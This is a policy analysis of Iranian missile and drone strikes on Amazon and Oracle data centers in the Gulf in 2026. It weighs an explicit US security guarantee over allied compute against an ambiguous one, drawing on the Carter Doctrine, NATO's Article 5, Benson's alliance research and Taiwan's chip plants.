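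The Guards warned that if more Iranian leaders were assassinated, the companies "should expect the destruction of their relevant units" from 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, according to NDTV. The Guards also told employees to leave their workplaces.

### Oracle, Bahrain again and a threat to Stargate

On April 1, Iranian missiles hit the telecom company Batelco's headquarters in Hamala, Bahrain, which housed AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center*. Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire. The business news outlet EnterpriseAM says that a second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April.

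The next day the Guards said they had also struck an Oracle data center in Dubai. Emirati officials did not confirm this, but their silence is weak evidence against the claim. As Gizmodo noted, the investigative group Bellingcat had just accused the Emirates of playing down damage and not acknowledging some successful drone strikes. On April 4, two days after Iran's claim, debris from an interception damaged an Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business park, without injuring anyone, according to Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026). That is much less damage than the destruction of a data center.

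Iran also tried to use a data center as leverage against the United States. On April 3 Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video with satellite imagery of Stargate UAE, the first phase of the 5-gigawatt campus, and threatened to strike it if Donald Trump carried out a threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The host's expensive new asset gave the adversary a way to pressure the guarantor, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the insurance argument.

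### What Amazon could not restore

A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting, but the data centers stayed down. On April 30, Amazon told customers that repairs would take months more, and it suspended their billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In May, the database company MongoDB, which runs some of its customers' systems on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region.

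In September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to a notice copied by StatusGator. It listed the other two zones as affected too, including the one that had worked normally in March. Amazon also said it had no way left to recover data in Bahrain that customers had not moved before the region went offline, and it promised another update in early 2027.

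More than 130 services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted that month, and Amazon had restored just five in each place, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers whose only copy was in a damaged zone were worst off. Emirati rules had made this more likely by generally requiring domestic companies to keep their data in the country. After the strikes, the government let some of these companies move their data abroad.

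### From the July fighting to December

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June but understood it differently. According to Hindustan Times' *See the New Fronts of the Iran War*, the Americans believed oil would flow freely through the Strait of Hormuz, while the Iranians believed Iran now controlled the waterway. The United States resumed bombing on July 7 after attacks on shipping, and the next day Trump declared the deal over.

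On July 21 the Guards announced that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation from Amazon or from American or Bahraini officials. The Guards presented the attack as a reply to a strike on Darkhovin, where Iran has been building a nuclear power plant. Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline, so outsiders could not check the claim by looking for a new outage, and even a direct hit would have had little effect on Amazon's customers.

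Trump halted major attacks on July 25, though smaller exchanges continued. In October, Iranian officials again threatened data centers. Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, warned that undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities could be attacked if the United States and Israel resumed their offensive, according to Europa Press' *Irán advierte a los países de la región contra "dar recursos* (2026). Less than a week later, the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and told governments and investors in the region to give nothing to AI companies that aided attacks on Iran. AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms* quotes him: "No finance, equity, land and energy. Assist them and face our enforcement."

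Rezaei's threat was conditional on a new offensive, and by early December one looked quite possible. Iran was refusing to reopen the strait, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. On December 4 Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to restart talks, as The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported.

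The attacks have not stopped construction in the Gulf. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that they failed to frighten off investors because the region still has its money, cheap energy and location. EnterpriseAM reported in October that work on more than $100 billion of major projects had generally continued, though the Emirates were considering spreading the big Abu Dhabi campus across the country. But several developers' boards had become warier of new commitments, and in September OpenAI had still not signed its lease at the campus.

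### What Washington said and did about the data centers

When the Guards threatened technology companies at the end of March, a White House official said that the American military "is and was prepared to curtail any attacks by Iran", as quoted in Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026), and cited a 90 percent fall in Iranian missile and drone attacks. The official was describing denial, the ability to stop attacks, and did not say what the United States would do if a missile got through, as happened the next day when missiles hit the Batelco building.

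The United States did not declare that its security guarantees covered compute, although CSIS had called for such a declaration in March. American aircraft were bombing Iran for much of this period, but for reasons that had little to do with the attacks on data centers, so it is hard to tell whether any particular American strike was a response to them.

The United States did send more chips, and in July it published a rule that grouped the Emirates with close American allies for export purposes. According to EnterpriseAM, the rule lets G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 buy advanced American chips without a license until April 2027, and gives eight American companies similar freedom for their Emirati projects. The Gulf governments' investment therefore bought access to technology. But the rule will also put more valuable hardware within range of Iranian drones, and the United States made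 no public promise with it about how it would respond to an attack on that hardware.

### How the guarantee to Qatar fared

Unlike the Emirates, Qatar had an American security guarantee, which Trump gave by executive order in September 2025. Iran had already struck Qatar in June 2025, after American bombers hit Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States did not respond militarily, according to Al-Monitor (2025), and the order was supposed to make another attack less likely.

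Iran attacked Qatar anyway after February 28. Strikes on Ras Laffan, the center of Qatar's gas industry, halted its production of liquefied natural gas, according to CSIS. The order covers critical infrastructure, which would include Ras Laffan under any sensible definition. On July 12, Qatar intercepted another missile attack, and falling debris injured three people, including a child, as Khaleej Times' *Attacks in the Middle East since US-Iran hostilities resumed on July 7* (2026) reported.

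So the order did not deter Iran. It is harder to say whether the United States honored it. American forces were taking military measures of the kind the order describes, but they had started before Iran attacked Qatar and would presumably have continued if it hadn't. In his July 10 letter to Congress, Trump justified the renewed strikes by citing a responsibility "to protect Americans" and American interests. It is unclear whether Washington ever formally invoked the order.

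Iran attacked Qatar less heavily than the Emirates, at which it had fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles by September. Someone defending Trump's order could credit it for the difference. Joseph Farsakh makes a similar comparison in his CSIS analysis of Gulf ambitions, but he attributes the difference to relations with Israel. The Emirates has had diplomatic and intelligence ties with Israel since the Abraham Accords, while Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have kept more distance. Iran also attacked Saudi Arabia and Kuwait less heavily, though neither had an order like Qatar's. On this evidence, Qatar's foreign policy probably protected it more than the order did.

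Qatar has since sought more protection, signing a defense pact with Saudi Arabia around the start of December, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026). At a conference in Doha that month, Iran's foreign minister said that his country aimed at American bases, not its neighbors, though "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand", according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the Guards' own claims about Amazon and Oracle.

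### What the case can show

The attacks weakened the insurance argument by showing that American ownership alone does not protect a data center from a country that the United States is bombing. Iran attacked these data centers partly because they were American. RUSI's researchers observe that a strike on any foreign company's data center, including a Chinese one, could have hurt the Gulf's reputation with investors. An American company was a more attractive target because hitting it also threatened the US stock market.

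Farsakh reports that officials in the region are asking whether alignment with Washington "paint[ed] a target" on them. There is little evidence that hosting data centers in particular made the Gulf states less safe overall. Soliman counts about 7,400 Iranian missiles and drones launched by May 6, of which roughly 400 got through. Only a handful are known to have damaged data centers, while others hit energy plants, ports and a hotel. Iran would almost certainly have attacked countries with American bases whether or not they hosted Amazon data centers, so the data centers probably affected what Iran hit more than whether it attacked.

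The attacks are much weaker evidence about whether a coverage declaration would work. No such declaration existed for compute, so Iran did not defy one. Iran was also already suffering the punishment that a declaration would threaten. A guarantor can threaten to bomb more targets, as Trump did with Iran's power plants, but that deters less than threatening a country at peace with war. Iran's leaders had just lost their head of state and may well have thought that doing nothing would be more dangerous than retaliating.

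The order for Qatar is the closest thing to a test of a declared guarantee, but it has the same problem, because it failed to deter a country that the United States had attacked first. A government considering an unprovoked strike on a data center in Norway or Japan would have far more to lose.

Iran did not attack the Gulf's data centers until the war. Fear of the United States may have deterred it before then, or it may have had no reason to attack them. The next attack may not show which explanation is right either. If Iran carries out the threat Rezaei made in October, it will be striking data centers in response to a new American and Israeli offensive, so it will again be retaliating while under attack.

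## The case for an explicit guarantee over allied compute

Emily Harding, who directs the intelligence and technology program at the Washington think tank CSIS, made the most direct proposal for such a guarantee in March 2026, soon after Iran hit Amazon's data centers. She wants the United States to announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on itself, and to respond with "decisive force" the first time someone tests this policy.

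Harding argues that the United States should not specify which companies count as critical, because leaving this vague would spread the protection widely without limiting the government's options. An adversary would know what the United States had promised but not exactly which companies the promise covered.

Her guarantee also applies to companies rather than countries. It would cover an Amazon data center in the Emirates, which has no defense treaty with the United States, but not a Norwegian government supercomputer. She does not limit it to data centers either. SpaceX is one of her examples of a company on the front line, so a literal reading might include its Starlink network, which Russian forces have repeatedly tried to jam in Ukraine.

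### The argument in steps

1. Modern armed forces and economies depend on compute.
2. Data centers cannot move out of danger.
3. The companies that own them have no air defenses.
4. If the guarantor stays silent, adversaries will conclude that they can attack these sites cheaply.
5. A stated line removes the attacker's doubt about whether the guarantor will respond, and so prevents attacks that rest on a miscalculation.

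Good evidence shows that armed forces depend on commercial compute. Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud, and Amazon hosts the American military's Maven system, according to RUSI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon treats computing power as a resource for fighting wars (Balents, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, 2026).

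It is much less clear that militaries depend on compute in places like the Gulf. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the United States requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country, unless the data is on Pentagon premises or an official authorizes an exception. Militaries are more likely to use foreign sites to run AI models, which works best close to the user. But there is no public evidence that any army used the data centers Iran hit. The evidence for economic dependence is stronger, because banks and payment companies did use them.

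Harding is right that technology companies have no armies or air defenses, but their host countries do. Winston Ma, in *Data centers under fire test Gulf sovereign AI ambitions*, writes that Gulf governments give data centers the same security priority as critical energy assets, and Gulf air defenses stopped most of what Iran fired. The guarantor's promise has to add something to the protection that hosts already provide.

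Harding also worries that companies left to protect themselves will become less willing to work with the armed forces. Two of her other recommendations address this more directly, and with much less risk of war. She wants the government to give these companies priority access to intelligence, and to consider acting as a backup insurer if private policies do not pay out for acts of war.

Korea in 1950 is a well-known precedent for the claim that silence invites attack. That January, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war anyway. Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced Stalin and Kim Il Sung, but an explicit guarantee is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. If Washington would use force over the loss of a large AI campus, it gains little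 by letting an adversary find that out only after attacking. The argument fails if Washington would not use force, because the guarantee would then be a bluff.

At the end of November, Mohsen Rezaei renewed his October threat, telling CNN that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking data centers linked to the United States (Ellie Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). A supporter of Harding's proposal could fairly complain that only Iran has said publicly what it will do about these data centers.

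### Support that stops short of a pledge

Few other writers go as far as Harding. Her colleagues Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin share much of her reasoning. In CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, which they wrote shortly before the war, they compare compute with oil. Both require huge upfront investment, are subject to export controls and deliberate disruption, and supply armed forces as well as civilian economies. Yacoubian and Zabin expect Gulf data centers to tie the United States to the region much more tightly than its official strategy reflects. They want policymakers to prepare to treat Gulf compute as a national security priority and to keep managing the region's conflicts, but they do not ask for a promise to fight.

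They also point out where the comparison with oil fails. Compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, so nobody can capture it at a single point, and a supplier would find it hard to impose anything like the old oil embargoes. A company can also build its next data center somewhere else, whereas oil deposits can't be moved. The United States does not yet need Gulf compute the way its allies needed Gulf oil in the 1970s. Together, all countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI compute.

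The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure Show Why the World Needs New Technological Alliances* (2026) makes no proposal that would oblige anyone to retaliate for an attack, so it isn't a call for a NATO of data centers. In it, Hans Wechsel, a former American diplomat who advised the head of US Central Command, calls for layered air defenses. He expects the threatened states to deploy them, with help from countries such as Ukraine, which made defense cooperation agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates in April. Under his "mutual-assistance agreements," compute providers would lend each other capacity after a severe disruption. He also suggests that countries keep some spare compute abroad in "AI embassies" under their own control.

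Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build AI infrastructure together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists forms of collaboration including faster approval of allied investment, a common policy on critical minerals, joint research on AI safety and security, and shared standards for reporting incidents. It does not list a defense pledge. The Brookings researchers mention new American defense commitments as a danger of building abroad.

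War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) is closer to Harding's premise, arguing that servers abroad now carry as much strategic weight as military bases once did. However, unlike a base, a data center does not house the guarantor's soldiers.

### What the Carter Doctrine needed

The United States has promised to defend a resource before. On January 23, 1980, a month after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use "any means necessary, including military force" to repel any attempt by an outside force to gain control of the Persian Gulf region. He told Congress that the region held more than two-thirds of the world's exportable oil.

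At the time, the United States had no military command dedicated to the Gulf, few bases near it and no quick way to get an army there. It set up a Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force that March. Over the next few years, it negotiated access to ports and airfields in Oman, Kenya and Somalia, expanded its base on the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia, and stationed ships carrying military equipment nearby. In 1983 the task force became Central Command, which still runs American operations in the region.

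The United States then had to fight in the Gulf. During the Iran-Iraq War, it put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and began escorting them in July 1987. A mine damaged one of the tankers in the first convoy. In April 1988 an Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate, and the US Navy responded by attacking Iranian ships and oil platforms. That July an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. More than half a million American troops took part in the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

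Carter's declaration took about a decade of spending and fighting to become credible to adversaries. An announcement about compute would presumably need similar backing, starting with air defenses near the sites.

Carter was also talking about an outside power taking control of the Gulf, while most threats to data centers are threats to damage them. The United States has a weaker record of responding to damage. In 2019, drones hit two Saudi oil processing facilities and disrupted nearly half of the country's production, an attack that Yacoubian and Zabin cite as a warning for data centers. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, but the United States blamed Iran. It imposed sanctions and sent troops and air defenses to Saudi Arabia, but it did not bomb Iran. An adversary may well doubt that the United States would launch airstrikes over the loss of a data center when it did not do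 so over the loss of nearly half of Saudi oil production.

### What a declaration would have to specify

A compute declaration could be as short as Carter's. In plain words, it might read:

> The United States will treat a destructive attack on any data center on an agreed list, whoever owns it, as an attack on the country where it stands. The United States will help that country defend the site and will respond to an attack with the measures it considers necessary, including military force.

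Publishing a list of the protected sites would show attackers which ones they must leave alone, but also whose loss would hurt the guarantor most. A secret list would avoid this problem but would not deter anyone. Either list would go out of date, because cloud providers can move work from one region to another without telling outsiders. A site that runs an ally's air defense software in June could be running an airline's bookings in July. The list would also have to include the transformers and cooling that keep each site working, since an attacker could disable the site by hitting those instead.

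It is no easier to decide which owners a guarantee should cover. The draft above ignores ownership, so in Malaysia it could commit the United States to defending machines that Chinese companies rent. Harding's proposal covers only American companies, but it can be hard to tell which companies are American. Under July's export rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to the US government for continued access to advanced chips if they have not become American companies by April 6, 2027. The rule does not define how a company becomes American, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). June Park, a political economist interviewed for the article, said it leaves open whether they would need to move their headquarters, come under an American parent or change their shareholders. Under Harding's proposal, a decision about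 export licenses could therefore determine whether the United States had promised to go to war over the largest AI campus in the Gulf.

Harding's proposal would also be hard to apply to shared buildings. The headquarters that Iran hit in Bahrain in April belonged to a local telecom company and contained Amazon equipment.

Both Harding's proposal and the draft have an odd result in countries without a defense treaty. The United States would promise to defend a data center in Abu Dhabi but not a nearby hospital, which would be awkward for an Emirati minister to explain to the public.

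The declaration would have to define an attack too. "Destructive" covers a missile but probably not a hack that takes a site offline for a week. It also leaves out the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Brookings counts such theft among the main risks of building abroad, and it could do the United States more lasting harm than a fire. But including it would mean treating espionage, which governments practice constantly, as a reason for war. Under its statements on cyberattacks and space, NATO makes such judgments case by case, and a compute declaration would probably take the same approach.

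A declaration would also have to address intent. Falling debris from an interception damaged an Oracle building in Dubai, and a drone that damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else. If the declaration ignored intent, it could commit the guarantor to retaliate for an accident. Requiring proof of intent, however, would let any attacker claim that the damage was accidental.

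Limiting the promise to unlawful attacks would exclude the sites that matter most to armed forces. Under the law of armed conflict, a data center becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. In the American view, as Just Security explains, the whole building is then a lawful target, including any civilian servers that an attacker could not avoid hitting.

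The draft follows NATO in leaving the response flexible, while Harding asks for decisive force. Her version is clearer, but it lets the adversary choose how to test it. Suppose a drone burns out one hall of servers and kills nobody, and the owner is a company that may or may not be on the unpublished list. The president would have to kill people over damaged equipment or let the policy fail the first time someone challenged it. If a militia had launched the drone, the president would also have to decide whether to strike the militia or the government that armed it.

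### Thousands of buildings or a few

The immediate objection to any such pledge is that it could cover thousands of buildings. *Data Center Warfare*, by Vogt and Kollars for the Modern War Institute, puts the number of data centers in the world at more than ten thousand. Ma counts 233 operating in the Gulf alone, of which the strikes on March 1 affected three. An adversary would not believe a pledge to go to war over every one of these, because no government would do it.

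Supporters can reply that the pledge need only cover a few sites. According to Vogt and Kollars, very large new campuses are concentrating much economic and military value in a few places. The biggest they name, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, are in the United States and need no guarantee. Google's large campus in Norway is already on NATO territory. The pledge might newly protect only the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a few other sites. A guarantor could realistically put air defenses around so few places.

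But the Emirati government is revising its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If it spreads the computers over many smaller sites, they will be harder to destroy, but the guarantor will have to lengthen its list of protected sites or drop those too small to qualify. If it drops them, the Emirates could lose American protection.

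A short list would probably also have left out every data center that Iran is known to have damaged in 2026. Those were ordinary cloud sites, and losing them hurt because banks and payment companies relied on them. If a declaration named only the largest campuses, an adversary might reasonably conclude that it didn't cover sites like these, just as South Korea seemed to be outside the US defense perimeter in 1950.

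## The case for leaving the guarantee ambiguous

A guarantor can avoid having to list the assets it protects by keeping its guarantee ambiguous. On this view, the United States should neither name the data centers, chip plants and drones that its promises cover nor rule any of them out. After an attack, it would base its response on the effects: how many people died, what the ally's forces could no longer do, and how long banks and hospitals were offline. It might respond with sanctions to a missile that burned out a half-empty server hall, but with airstrikes to a hack that disabled an ally's air defenses for a night. NATO already takes roughly this approach to cyberattacks and attacks in space, and Emily Harding uses part of it by leaving open which companies her guarantee covers.

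One reason to keep quiet is that any list of protected sites shows an adversary which sites it could attack without triggering the guarantee. With an effects test, the guarantor also doesn't need to know in advance what each building is running, but it would have to find out after an attack, which could be slow. Amazon took almost 36 hours to mention drones, and an ally may not want to reveal which of its military systems has just failed.

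The other reason is moral hazard, meaning that an ally takes greater risks because someone else has promised to protect it. An ally that expects to be rescued might provoke a hostile neighbor or let another country use its data centers in a war. It might also spend less on air defenses, and companies might build where power is cheap rather than where the site is safe, much as people with subsidized flood insurance build on flood plains. Allies and companies that cannot count on the guarantor have to bear more of the risk themselves.

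### How Article 5 came to leave members a choice

Western European governments wanted a treaty that clearly obliged the United States to fight, according to American Heritage. In February 1949, Senators Vandenberg and Connally negotiated the wording with Secretary of State Dean Acheson and got it softened. On February 5, according to a State Department memo, Vandenberg preferred a version without the words "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". In another conversation, also recorded in a State Department memo, he insisted that each country decide for itself what action to take, and Connally suggested adding "as it may deem necessary". Connally would have softened the treaty further by calling an attack on one member merely a threat to the peace of all.

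According to Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* (1949), President Harry Truman favored the draft of Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty with the phrase "including the use of armed force" and would accept another only after "a stout fight". The final article contains that phrase and the word "forthwith", but it lets each member choose what action to take.

Acheson explained publicly that an attack on an ally would not automatically put the United States at war. Some senators doubted this. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, Forrest Donnell of Missouri asked whether sending ten gallons of coal oil would satisfy the treaty if Russia invaded Norway, and he thought it plainly would not. When NATO did invoke Article 5 in 2001, Britain joined the American campaign in Afghanistan on its first day, while the German parliament did not approve its 3,900 troops until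 November.

Article 5 already covers a missile strike on a Norwegian data center, so ambiguity about AI assets would matter mainly for hacking and sabotage, and for partners without a mutual defense treaty, such as the Emirates.

### Deterring an enemy without emboldening an ally

Political scientist Brett Benson's *Constructing International Security* (2012) makes one of the most detailed arguments for ambiguous promises. It uses the example of Quemoy, a small island a few miles off the Chinese coast. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which had fled to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, still held Quemoy when Mao Zedong's forces began shelling it in 1954. The United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but the treaty could extend to other islands only if both governments agreed. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the approach "deterrence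 by uncertainty".

Dulles was firmer about Taiwan than about Quemoy because Chiang could have used Quemoy to start a war. Skirmishes were common around the offshore islands, and Washington would have struggled to tell who had started a particular fight. In secret notes, the United States told Chiang that it would decide for itself whether to help. Meanwhile, Dulles and President Dwight Eisenhower tried to frighten Mao by talking openly about using nuclear weapons.

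The uncertainty did not keep the United States out of the conflict when China resumed heavy shelling in 1958. American warships escorted supply convoys toward islands that the United States had never clearly promised to defend.

In Benson's theory, the guarantor chooses what kind of promise to make before the ally and the adversary start bargaining. If those two fail to agree, they go to war, and the guarantor decides how much help to send. An unconditional promise makes war less damaging for the ally, which then holds out for better terms. The guarantor cannot easily solve this by promising only limited help, because a powerful state that joins a war will want to win it, and the ally knows that.

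Benson thinks two other kinds of promise can work better. Under a conditional promise, the guarantor helps only if the adversary attacks first. Under a probabilistic promise, the guarantor may or may not help, often because another body such as Congress has the final say. The ally then has to consider that it might fight alone, and the adversary has to consider that it might face both countries. *A Theory of Commitment Design*, the chapter with the formal models, adds that this uncertainty gives both sides a reason to make moderate demands, so the guarantor tends to prefer the resulting settlements.

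Another Benson chapter, *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design*, predicts that ambiguity will be more common when the guarantor and ally want different things, when the ally is much weaker, and when hostile acts are hard to observe. The Emirates fits fairly well. It is far weaker than the United States and has its own aims in the region. Outsiders also often cannot tell who hacked a data center, which would make a conditional promise hard to apply.

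### When emboldening an ally helps

Moral hazard can sometimes prevent a war. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (2013), Benson, Adam Meirowitz and Kristopher Ramsay model a challenger and two possible targets that can promise each other aid. The challenger decides whether to threaten one of them, and the threatened target then gives in or fights. Only that target knows how much a war would harm it.

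Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target holds something worth 100 and the challenger demands 60 of it. If the challenger went to war, it would have a 30 percent chance of winning the whole 100 and would suffer losses of 40 from the fighting itself, so on average it would end up 10 worse off. The target's losses from fighting are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

The target keeps 40 if it gives in. If it fights, it keeps 70 on average, minus its cost of fighting, so it fights only when that cost is below 30. That gives the challenger a 70 percent chance of getting 60 without a war, so a threat is well worth the risk. Suppose an ally promises the target aid worth 70 if there is a war. The target will then fight whatever its cost. The challenger knows this and makes no threat, so the ally never has to send the aid.

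The same promise does harm if war reduces the challenger's payoff by only 20. The challenger gains 10 on average even against a target that is sure to resist, so it makes the threat anyway, and the promise raises the chance of war from 30 percent to 100 percent. In cases like this, the targets in the model do best by making no promises to each other.

In the earlier example, where the challenger's war costs are 40, if the ally offers only a 50 percent chance of the aid, the target fights 65 percent of the time, but the challenger still gains 14.5 on average by making the threat. The ambiguous guarantee more than doubles the risk of war without deterring the challenger. This counts against ambiguity, but the targets in this model never start a crisis, so the model leaves out the behavior that ambiguity is supposed to restrain.

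Whether to be vague depends on whether the guarantor worries more about its ally or its adversary. A firm promise is better if the ally is cautious and the adversary would back down if it were sure the guarantor would fight. Ambiguity makes more sense when the ally might provoke a war.

### What the alliance data show

In *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), Benson tested how different promises affected conflicts between 1816 and 2000. He found that a conditional promise of defense reduced the predicted chance that one country would start a dispute with another in a given year from 0.63 percent to 0.52 percent. For weak states with a powerful ally, the chance of a violent attack fell by 39 percent. Promises that let the protected state strike first were associated with more attacks on that state.

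Benson's results for ambiguous promises are weaker. He found no significant effect on disputes overall or on violent attacks, though weak states with such promises faced fewer nonviolent disputes, such as threats and shows of force. He counts a treaty as ambiguous if members can choose how much help to send. NATO's treaty seems to fit that definition, but he does not say in the article how he classified it. Guarantors may also choose ambiguity where war is already more likely, which would make ambiguous promises look less effective than they are.

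*Ally provocateur* (2013), by Benson, Patrick Bentley and James Lee Ray, examines whether promises embolden allies. Its model's coefficients imply that, for states that wanted to change the status quo, the chance of starting a dispute rises from about a third without an alliance to nearly half with an unconditional promise. The article calls the effect "dramatic" but reports a rise from only 32.1 to 32.5 percent. Those percentages appear to come from adding up marginal effects calculated for an average pair of states, which is not valid in this kind of model.

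The emboldening effect may be large, but the evidence for it comes from only 159 cases in which a dissatisfied state had an unconditional promise. The article does not test ambiguous promises separately. Its findings give a guarantor a reason to avoid unconditional promises, but the guarantor could do so by making a conditional promise, which has the better record of deterring attacks.

### Taiwan and its chip plants

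American policy toward Taiwan inspired Benson's book. The 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan lapsed at the start of 1980, a year after the United States recognized the government in Beijing. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, an attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force would be of "grave concern" to the United States. The United States also sells Taiwan weapons, but the act contains no promise to fight. Successive administrations have hoped that this "strategic ambiguity" would discourage China from invading and Taiwan from declaring independence.

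George W. Bush tried a clearer commitment in April 2001, when he said the United States would do whatever it took to help Taiwan defend itself. Over the next two years, Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, described Taiwan and China as separate countries and planned a referendum that angered Beijing. Bush publicly rebuked him in December 2003. Chen was facing an election, so Bush's pledge may have had little to do with his actions, but defenders of ambiguity worry that clear guarantees encourage this sort of behavior.

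Joe Biden said four times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials insisted that the policy had not changed. In February 2025, Donald Trump declined to say whether it would. Templeman (2026), in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, wants Washington to clarify which vital interests are at stake there, so that its commitment to keeping the peace is more credible. Washington could do this and keep the ambiguity, because it can explain why Taiwan matters without saying how it would respond to an attack.

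The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. It refers to the idea that the world depends so heavily on Taiwan's chip plants that the United States would have to defend the island, and that China would hurt itself by attacking.

The dependence on Taiwan's chips is real, but it cannot be the main reason for American support. As Templeman notes, the United States has been Taiwan's main security provider since 1950. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was founded in 1987. China did not invade in the decades before that either, so its restraint since then is weak evidence that the chips deter it.

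American officials have also been trying to reduce the dependence. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion in March 2025. That September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed splitting production evenly between the United States and Taiwan. He treated the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan as a weakness in its defense, arguing that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan if it had to get nearly all its chips from there. Taiwan's government rejected the idea, but in January 2026 it accepted a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States. New plants take years to build, so the shield will not disappear soon.

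The effect on China is harder to judge. American export controls stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, so China has less to lose if the plants close. But Chinese companies still use smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, most of which are made in Taiwan.

A valuable chip plant can also attract an attack. China would probably find a captured plant hard to run without foreign parts, chemicals, software and engineers. It might gain more by destroying the plants if it expected their loss to hurt the United States more than China. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy its own plants. Taiwan's voters could reasonably object to a plan that involves destroying their main industry.

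Data centers are easier to reuse than chip plants, because an invader could ship captured Nvidia chips home and they would work wherever there was power. Vogt and Kollars note in their Modern War Institute article that most analysts expect an invading force to concentrate on major ports or the area around Taipei. The new data centers in the south could therefore give the invader another objective and Taiwan another area to defend. They give the United States much less reason to fight than the chip plants do, because American companies could replace lost computing elsewhere far sooner than lost chipmaking.

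A vague promise is most believable when the guarantor's stake is obvious, as it is in Taiwan. China can see how much the United States depends on the island's chip plants, so it has reason to take even an unstated threat seriously. Iran had much less reason to think the United States would fight over an ordinary Amazon site in Bahrain, so an unstated guarantee would add little protection there.

### Small steps

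Vague promises are often criticized. Many historians blame Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, for refusing in July 1914 to promise either neutrality to Germany or support to France and Russia. Critics similarly fault the mixed signals the United States sent before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The economist Thomas Schelling objected to the Quemoy policy in 1960, arguing that any loophole the adversary can see makes a threat less credible.

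Schelling later described how an adversary can exploit such loopholes a little at a time. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades a bit deeper, and no single step seems worth a fight.

An attacker could escalate against data centers in small steps. It might disable a cable for a day, then start a fire at a substation, then fly a drone into an empty server hall at night. If the guarantor judges attacks by their effects, each incident could fall below whatever it privately considers serious. By the time the attacker hit a site that mattered, it would have seen the guarantor let several attacks pass.

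Defenders of ambiguity can reply that clear lines also leave room for low-level provocations. The United States has said explicitly that its defense treaty with Japan covers the Senkakus, and Chinese government ships patrol there anyway. An attacker could also use a published threshold to judge how far it could safely go. A guarantor that has not published one can respond to the combined effect of several incidents. NATO leaders allowed for this in 2021, when they agreed that the cumulative impact of significant cyberattacks might amount to an armed attack.

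Ambiguity leaves the guarantor free to act or to do nothing, and after each small attack doing nothing will usually look easier. The policy would work better if the guarantor answered minor attacks with minor penalties from the start, such as sanctions after the cut cable and extra air defenses after the drone. It could do that without publishing a list, but it would have to identify the attacker each time.

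## The case for hardening and dispersing compute instead

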